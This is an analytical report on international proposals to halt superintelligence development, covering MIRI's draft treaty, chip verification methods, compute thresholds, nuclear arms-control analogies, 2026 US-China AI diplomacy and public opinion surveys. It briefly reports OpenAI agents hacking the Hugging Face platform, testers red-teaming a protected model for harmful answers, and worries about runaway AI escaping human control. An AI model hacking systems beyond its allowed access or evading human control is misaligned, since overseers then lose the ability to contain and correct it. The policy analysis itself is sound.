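Compute limits would weaken over time without a limit on research, because better algorithms produce the same abilities with fewer calculations. The draft would restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Scientists could still develop AI for a particular use, such as medical diagnosis.

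Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. But tens of millions of people may have some technical knowledge of AI, and according to the draft's commentary, a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to machine intelligence without anyone noticing. A research ban would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. The closest precedent is the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is compatible with free speech.

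### Inspection, force and withdrawal

Under the draft, a country that suspected a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved the request by consensus, the suspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours. The consensus rule would let the United States and China each veto an inspection of its own territory, much as Moscow could veto complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent inspectors at declared sites, asylum for whistleblowers and separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts, though none of these guarantees entry to an undeclared building.

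If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The ABM and INF treaties had no such provisions. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The United States and China would find it much harder to rely on each other's promise not to retaliate.

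A party could withdraw after twelve months' notice, twice as long as the ABM Treaty required. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and other parties could still take protective actions against it afterward. The commentary acknowledges that such terms are hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. It suggests stronger mechanisms, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips.

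### The drafters' own doubts

Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it then. They warned that new development methods could undermine it and that the political will to adopt it did not exist. They repeated both reservations in the 2026 version. They also accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors and creating powers that a government could abuse. They regard the historical precedents as evidence that governments can agree to such clauses, but not as evidence that the clauses would work.

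MIRI does not expect governments to sign the whole draft at once. It says the United States and China could begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by counting their own chips. They could then test inspection methods together and warn each other of major training runs before negotiating binding limits. The early steps would not slow anyone's AI development, so they would reveal little about whether either government was prepared to stop it.

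### Methods of checking and how ready they are

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed how one government could check another's AI work. They assumed that the government under inspection would use all its resources to cheat. Most of the methods needed years of research, but Scher and Thiergart found that physical access to data centers could often replace the missing technology.

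| Method | What it would show | Readiness in the survey | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Registered chips have not left the building | Usable at once, with access | Does not show what the chips are calculating |
| Location signals from the chips | Roughly where each chip is | Probably needs more secure chips | An owner who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its position |
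| Rerunning some of the declared work | The operator's records are true | Needs a data center that both sides trust | Neither side may trust one with its code |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The groups cannot train a large model together | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment | Better methods of training over slow connections |
| Secure processor beside each chip | The chip is doing the declared work | One version could take less than two years to design and test | Must resist tampering by a state |
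| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Usable at once, with strong precedent | Someone has to be willing to talk |

Slow connections restrict training without preventing inference because the two move different amounts of data. Chips training a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while a group that only runs a model mostly sends out text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else. The group could then answer users' questions but contribute little to a large training run elsewhere.

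Progress since the survey seems modest. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance in secure monitoring built into chips, and still expected good versions to take two to five years. Fitting them to existing chips might take one or two years if officials already knew where the chips were. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on people inside data centers. Work in 2026 has compared AI with particular parts of the nuclear system. Krawec, in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools one by one. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, try to measure how intensive past verification was, because some tools give much more assurance than others.

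The INF Treaty also relied on human inspectors, but their task was easier. The online essay *If you can't trust then verify* describes American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory x-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile. A forbidden model can be trained in a data center without anything suspicious passing through the gate, so inspectors would have to monitor the computing inside.

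### What the checks would miss

Better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continued, then two years after signing, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had taken 9 times as much compute at the start. After four years, it would achieve what had taken 81 times as much. After about 4.2 years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval and which sixteen chips could complete in a week, would achieve what had taken 10²⁴ FLOP, the level of the ban, at the start.

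The research ban is supposed to slow this trend, but nobody knows by how much. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The technical body would test new models and lower the limits as algorithms improved, but with each reduction inspectors would have to find smaller groups of chips.

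Small groups of chips are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 12 days and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. With 2025 algorithms, that much computation would produce only a model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, so one such site would matter little at first, but more each year as algorithms improved. Several sites could also train one model together over a network. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, but this does not account for chips already sold.

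The agreement could not recall existing models either. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit and had released the weights of many for anyone to copy. The draft would limit further training of these models, but it would not limit new ways of prompting them, which can also bring out new abilities.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues mainly controls training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They wrote that governments would have to control how people used models that could, which is more intrusive and harder to check than controlling training. Models have since taken on a growing share of AI research, so an agreement signed in late 2026 would probably need controls on use, which the draft leaves largely undeveloped.

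### When to lift the limits

The draft treaty would last indefinitely. Its commentary suggests that governments could lift the limits once researchers had been solving safety problems for years and agreed that their methods worked. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the terms for ending earlier treaties, including the Washington, ABM and nonproliferation treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention. None named a condition that would show its purpose had been achieved. They mostly set out how a state could withdraw before then.

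Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning whether the condition is met only when the danger has fallen. It is followed by how much freedom the condition leaves to states, whether they can verify it, and whether it has worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but its arrival would not show that the danger had fallen. Companies could also prepare to resume at full speed on the day the limits expired, as Britain did when it began building two battleships on the first day it legally could. A period without AI accidents is also easy to verify, but it would not show that development without limits was safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

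Finke gives the highest mark for accuracy only to progress in safety research and in society's preparations, and there is no agreed way to measure that progress. One possible test is to pay people to try to make a model produce harmful answers. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours on a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had lifted its limits after the first result would have overestimated the model's security.

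Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions open at first. The limits would apply for five years while a new organization worked out what should replace them. If the parties could not agree on its proposal, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Either the United States or China could end them by refusing an extension. Under the MIRI draft, the limits would stay in place by default, because either country could block any loosening of them.

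The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would require only four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a large AI data center so far took about that long and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, which is meant to ensure that a departing country leaves without its chips. Governments may find it easier to sign a treaty they can leave quickly and with little loss, but such a treaty's limits are also easier to abandon.

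If no one outside the treaty could catch up, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is a poor example, because Japan ended it just by giving notice.

### The dispute over nuclear lessons

The MIRI draft borrows many of its mechanisms from nuclear agreements, which earlier writers on AI had also drawn on. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied the record of nuclear inspections for lessons that apply to AI, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the comparison conceptually flawed because nuclear weapons have one military purpose, while people use AI throughout the economy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan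 Project Mindset*, likewise argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Hatz, however, sees value in the differences, which can show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

Specialists also disagree about what made nuclear agreements possible. The Center for Humane Technology, which wants the United States and China to agree on limits for dangerous uses of AI, mainly credits the invention of ways to count and identify weapons. Panda and McKeon (2026) answer in *Trust, but P(verify)* that technical limits constrained nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles were political. The failure to agree on inspections in 1963 supports their view. They still want the technical work on AI verification done now, so that it is ready if governments become interested, and they propose an exchange between verification experts.

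They also warn against planning for the worst case. Nuclear governments never ruled out a surprise attack, and uncertainty about a rival can lead to dangerous decisions. The MIRI draft is built around a worst case, and according to its commentary, a successful violation "cannot be allowed to happen even once". No arms control inspectors have ever met that standard, and a government that demanded it would probably never sign. Scher and colleagues would reply that one violation could kill everyone, whereas an undetected missile or two would not have decided a nuclear war. Both positions are consistent, and the choice between them depends on how likely one thinks it is that a violation would kill everyone.

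Daley is mainly concerned with secrecy and takes up Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections reveal more than violations. AI could make this worse, because a program that is better at finding cheating in inspection data is also better at inferring other secrets from the same data. Limiting what inspectors see to protect those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents can use to demand more inspection.

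Lawfare describes cryptographic methods by which a country could run agreed software on its private data and prove that the result was correct without showing the data. This could keep private much of what inspectors would otherwise see. But Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a determined state, and a proof about registered chips gives no information about hidden ones.

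Even perfect verification would not give rivals a reason to stop. Daley notes that some nuclear treaties rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. If the first country to build a much stronger AI gained a lasting advantage, the country in the lead would have little reason to accept limits. Daley considers a weaker agreement, in which the two countries would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to stop. This could reduce surprises if both expected the race to stay close. Scher and colleagues think the winner would gain no advantage, because it would lose control of its own system. In the earlier worked example of cheating, finishing the weapon would then be a disaster for the country that built it. This argument would persuade only governments that share their view of the risk.

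Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at an American national laboratory, doubt in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control is ready for AI. They point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that distinguished an SS-20 from a permitted missile. No comparable instrument can show that a model is dangerous. A compute limit avoids this problem because it requires measuring only the amount of calculation, but that amount becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as algorithms improve.

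They add that private companies lead AI development and that it moves faster than diplomacy. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, agree that laboratories can change global security before states can design rules. According to Arms Control Today, which published their article, they want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices become difficult to reverse. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider domestic AI governance more urgent than an international framework. The two tasks overlap, because a government that cannot monitor its own companies could not ensure that they follow an international agreement. The United States had to pass a law in 1998 to bind its chemical industry to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and an AI agreement would need similar laws.

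The strongest opponents would reject even an agreement that inspectors could verify. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy argues that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while China's Communist Party would make sure that China did not. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a government can cheat in this way under a treaty without inspectors, but Soviet compliance with the INF Treaty, which had inspectors, is evidence against this argument. The MIRI draft doesn't depend on Chinese courts because it would place American inspectors in China's declared data centers, but it has no equally good way to check undeclared ones.

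### A test ban for computers

The draft would use all four ways a treaty can end a weapons program. Its first article bans superintelligence. Scher and colleagues compare this with the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which also banned a weapon that hardly anyone had yet. But few armies wanted those lasers, and whether the protocol covered a weapon depended on what its designers intended. The AI draft avoids this dependence on intent by presuming that any unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

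The limits on compute and chip clusters are caps, like the one in the ABM Treaty that helped make Safeguard pointless. A compute cap would remove the reason to build new data centers for training, but existing ones would still be worth keeping because they could earn money running permitted models. The same hardware could be used for forbidden training runs, so a country that left the agreement and kept it could resume them quickly. The plan's early stages would work through domestic politics, if at all. Public warnings about training runs could give opponents of AI development new arguments, much as the signing of the ABM Treaty did for Safeguard's critics.

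The compute limit most resembles the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Both forbid an activity that the program needs, and both cover harmless uses along with dangerous ones because outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. The 1963 treaty ruled out even a peaceful version of Orion, a proposed spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions. Under the draft, a company would need an exemption to build a larger model even if it wanted the model only to translate novels.

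But a nuclear explosion in the air or in space is visible from far away, and Orion could not have flown without one, however much its design improved. A training run takes place indoors, on machines that may be doing permitted work the next day. It is closer to an underground nuclear test, which other countries could not reliably check without inspectors. Nobody knows how little compute superintelligence would need, so a developer might eventually build it without exceeding the compute limit.

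A secret training run would also give a violator more than a secret bomb test in space would have. A country would have learned something about its bomb's design from one test, but it would still have had to build and deploy a weapon. A training run produces the model itself, which the developer can copy within hours. Inspectors would therefore have to detect the run before it finished, which could mean within 12 days at a hidden site with 1,000 chips.

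AI companies would have an incentive to move to whatever remained legal, such as smaller models and new ways of using old ones, just as the weapons laboratories had after 1963. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. A limit on compute alone would be unlikely to make AI companies run out of money, because they have paying customers, whereas Orion had no sponsor for the work that was still legal.

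## Government conduct and opinion surveys on stopping AI

Any agreement to halt AI would need the consent of the United States and China, and in late 2026 both want to lead in the technology. It would also have to stop work that is mostly privately funded. Orion and Grand Forks depended on public money, but Congress doesn't fund the strongest American AI models.

### State programs and private laboratories

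Private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build those models, and the government is mainly a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to apply their technology to military work. Armed forces can use AI to analyze intelligence, recommend targets, steer vehicles and do office work, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

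The department also has its own weapons programs. Its budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems such as drones and uncrewed ships. Congress could end these programs by refusing to fund them, as it did with Safeguard, but the companies would go on training general-purpose models.

The Chinese government directs its industry more closely than the American government does. Its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and in January 2025 state-backed investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. But companies build the leading models in China, as they do in the United States. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund. A government budget cut would therefore not stop Chinese development either. Chinese officials can, however, stop a company more easily than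 American officials can. In November 2020 they halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin.

### Money that Congress does not control

OpenAI's annualized revenue (its recent monthly sales multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If the Defense Department had paid its whole $200 million contract in one year, the payment would have equaled 0.4 percent of that revenue. Canceling ten such contracts would cost the company 4 percent of its annualized revenue.

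OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Investors cover the loss, so they are the closest equivalent to the committees that once funded Safeguard. But there are many investors, in several countries, and a company that one turns down can ask another, whereas Orion's engineers had only two agencies to ask. Google depends less on outside money because it can pay for AI out of its advertising profits.

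The government has other ways to slow these companies, such as refusing permits for data centers or restricting chip sales. To stop them from training models, it would need a law that applies to what they do with their own money.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches companies

A treaty binds states but doesn't automatically bind the companies inside them. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty is enforceable as domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute implementing it or the treaty was meant to take effect by itself. An AI treaty would almost certainly need a statute, since only Congress can create the federal crimes and penalties that would make companies obey.

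The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Article VII requires each party to apply the convention's prohibitions to everyone on its territory, including companies. Each party must also set up a national authority to deal with inspectors from an international organization in The Hague.

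The rules for a plant depend on what it makes and how much. The convention lists the most dangerous chemicals in three schedules.

| Schedule | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve agents and mustard gas | A country may hold no more than 1 tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | For most of these chemicals, a plant must declare its activity above 1 tonne a year and accept inspections above 10 tonnes |
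| 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | A plant must declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and its site may face inspection above 200 tonnes |

Companies report to the national authority, which passes the information to The Hague. Inspectors normally give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours' notice for Schedule 3. Plant staff can keep unrelated trade secrets out of sight as long as the inspectors can still confirm what they came to check. Any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, and the organization's Executive Council can block it only by a three-quarters majority. The MIRI draft on AI would instead require its council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus.

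Congress passed a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, eighteen months after the Senate approved the treaty. The law made it a crime to produce or possess a chemical weapon, and it required companies to file reports and admit inspectors. If an owner refuses entry, the government needs a warrant. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. American companies did not start filing their reports until 2000, three years after the Senate's approval. A similar delay in an AI agreement would give developers time to train several generations of models before inspectors arrived.

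The courts can also narrow a law that implements an arms control treaty. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car door and mailbox, because Congress had not clearly intended the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention to cover such local crimes. To implement an AI treaty, Congress would therefore have to define forbidden AI training precisely. A limit on training compute would be easier to defend in court than a ban on "superintelligence", a word the government now also uses for ordinary AI.

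The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and had helped design its inspections. The industry's trade association warned that companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade with non-members. The industry also gave up very little, since it made its money from plastics and pesticides and did not want to sell nerve gas. Under a treaty to stop AI, AI companies would have to give up their next main product, so Congress can expect much more resistance from them.

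Some AI companies might welcome a limit that applied to everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development that month and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports both decisions. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A binding rule for all countries would address Amodei's worry about China, which a company cannot do by slowing down alone.

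### The September agreement between Washington and Beijing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026, a few days before President Xi Jinping visited the White House. The American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) counts these talks as the first session of a new AI dialogue, which Bessent and He lead as part of the two countries' trade negotiations.

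At the end of Xi's visit, the White House announced that the United States and China had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits". They would hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

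The governments described even this modest agreement differently. The White House said that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese State Council, in a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and did not use the new name. This difference matters little for a discussion, but a treaty banning superintelligence would require both governments to define the word the same way.

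Lonergan writes that these measures would not restrain either country's AI development, have no means of verification or enforcement, and are not arms control. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals' behavior easier to understand and so reduce the risk of accidental war. The Cold War had many such measures, including the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up on 20 June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The hotline showed that the two governments could make small agreements while negotiating a larger one, but it did not lead to the treaty, which negotiators had been discussing since 1958. Washington and Beijing do not appear to be holding similar negotiations on limiting AI.

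### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, China, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Another account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

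Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for the countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention a session of the AI dialogue, and Bessent didn't describe one in the next-day remarks that Reuters reported. The leaders discussed AI in November, loosely as promised, but it is unclear whether Bessent and He held a second formal session.

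Bessent did tell CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two phrases differ in scope, because a drone's choice of a single target is a military decision but hardly a major military action. The Chinese account contains no military pledge, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

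The pledge resembles one from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge covers more kinds of decisions, but so far only an American official has described it publicly. Even a clear and binding version would restrict one use of AI and leave both countries free to build stronger models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator, which makes it weak evidence, and the Chinese account contains nothing like the phrase "minimum guardrails".

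### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after announcing the dialogue with China, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. An executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

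In December the White House set dates for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are to follow by 31 January 2027. Auditors could discover dangerous practices, and a company might then delay a model. But these steps don't limit training, and the commitments are voluntary, so breaking them would not be illegal.

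| Commitment in 2026 | What it provides | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue, September | Talks about risks and benefits | None |
| US-China incident channel, September | Warnings about serious incidents | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November, as Bessent described it | A person takes part in major military actions | None, but it would restrict one use |
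| White House accord, September | Company safety teams and outside auditors | None |

None of these commitments is a halt, a pause or a cap. They are closest to the early steps in MIRI's plan.

The government measure that most directly restricts AI development is the United States' limit on chip sales to China. The most advanced chip that China can buy with a license is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese orders for it were few because China was trying to build its own supply. The restriction may slow Chinese companies by reducing their computing power, but it is meant to keep the United States ahead and does not limit American training.

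### What the governments say about slowing down

In September, the Trump administration rejected industry calls to slow AI research and stressed the race with China, according to an Axios report summarized in Guancha's article on Bessent and "shared risks" (2026). Trump told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

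Bessent leaves it to AI companies to decide whether to slow down. When asked about OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, he blamed OpenAI's management and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's report on the planned Shenzhen talks. He also wanted the United States and China to agree on how to handle runaway AI agents and hackers outside government control. In November he argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

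Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, objects to international control in principle. Stan quotes him saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A halt treaty with inspectors and an executive council would be global governance in this sense.

Chinese officials sound friendlier to cooperation. Xi said in Washington that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. On 16 November, when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive groups (Zeng, China News Service, 2026). A China Daily editorial on US-China AI dialogue (2026) called for cooperation with limited competition and accused Washington of contradicting itself by restricting high-technology exports.

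None of these Chinese statements proposes slowing down. Beijing complains that American restrictions hold back Chinese companies, which is almost the opposite of asking for a halt. China could still favor a treaty that bound both countries equally, especially while it is behind, because it would stop the American lead from growing. The phrase "under human control" would fit that position, but it would fit equally well with a policy of building more powerful AI as fast as possible and supervising it.

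### Arguments about a deal

People who expect more cooperation point first to the shared danger, since AI that escaped human control, or terrorists who used AI, would threaten both China and the United States. The two countries' leaders also have an unusually active relationship. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they had met three times in 2026 by November and expected to meet again in Miami in December. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research institute, who thinks regular contact between officials and between the two armed forces could make relations stable beyond the leaders' friendship. It also reports that the Washington summit produced a promise to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

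These are mainly arguments for more talks and warnings. They support a halt only if officials decide the danger outweighs the advantage they hope to gain. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University doubts this will happen soon. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but their public commitment to competing makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told Ng that the two sides might start with farm trade because progress on AI and chip exports is harder and easy agreements could build trust. The trade talks give the AI dialogue regular meetings and senior officials. But they also tie it to tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute could interrupt discussions of runaway AI.

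The sceptics have the better evidence for the next year or two, since both governments have said what they want and neither has asked for a halt. A serious accident could quickly change the governments' position. The Kennedy administration wanted a test ban well before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the crisis made both superpowers more willing to compromise. An AI accident might have a similar effect, or it might persuade each government that it needed stronger AI of its own for defense.

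### What surveys find

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The survey found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 percent includes people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing, so support for a permanent ban was lower.

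Questions about slowing down get even larger majorities. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group concerned with American technological leadership, surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while nine percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. Respondents did not have to say how much delay they would accept, so someone who would accept a month for safety tests could give the same answer as someone who wanted a ten-year halt.

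Support is lower when the question is about a pause. In April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, the research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults. It estimated that 51 percent of the public would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25 percent would oppose it. This survey is older than the others, so the difference may reflect a change in opinion as well as the question's wording.

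AI researchers are more divided. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In late 2023, they asked some of them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, including about 5 percent who chose "much slower", while 27 percent chose the current speed and 38 percent chose faster progress. The question did not offer a halt. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad. Many researchers evidently think the risk is substantial and still don't want much slower progress. Some may expect faster progress to bring better safety methods or may value the benefits more highly, and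 their careers also depend on the field.

The Pew Research Center asked the public and AI experts the same questions in 2024. Of 1,013 American experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of 5,410 adults. But 56 percent of the experts and 58 percent of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Concern about too little regulation is common even among people who expect AI to be good for the country, so it is a poor measure of support for stopping AI.

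All these surveys were conducted before the events of 2026. ABC News reports that public concern was growing before the September summit. That month an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over safety, and another warned of a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Support for a halt may have risen since the surveys, but news coverage alone can't show by how much.

### From opinion to policy

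The campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s shows that survey answers can be weak predictors of policy. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, and polls commonly found that about 70 percent of Americans agreed. In November 1982, voters approved the idea in eight of the nine states that held statewide votes. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983. President Reagan opposed the freeze, neither country froze its forces, and American missiles began arriving in Western Europe that autumn.

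Voters who supported the nuclear freeze in a poll could still vote for Reagan because they cared more about the economy or trusted him to negotiate. Voters who tell a survey they support stopping AI could also vote on other issues, especially if a halt might mean a lower pension, no improvement in medical software and inspectors in American data centers. An opinion is more likely to affect policy if voters would change their vote over it. Public pressure may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but he signed the INF Treaty in 1987, after a new Soviet leader had come to power. American opinion also gives little direct evidence of what China would accept.

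### Are Safeguard's weaknesses present?

AI still has strong political sponsors in both countries, whereas Safeguard had few powerful defenders left by 1975. Public distrust of AI is high, but neither government has treated it as a reason to stop. A budget vote like the one in 1975 would not apply to the companies developing AI.

Doubts about AI's usefulness are also weaker. Many officials thought Safeguard would protect hardly anything, whereas governments fear that AI will give their rivals too much power. Businesses are less sure of the benefits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that only 37 percent of surveyed companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Disappointed companies may buy less AI, but developers would probably respond by trying to build something better.

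High costs are the closest parallel. OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue in the third quarter, and its annualized revenue barely changed in October and November. AI shares fell sharply in November as investors worried about financing and returns, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). If investors stopped covering such losses, some companies would have to cut training or close. Others would survive on their profits or government money, and buyers could get failed companies' chips cheaply. A financial crash would therefore be more likely to slow AI development than to end it.

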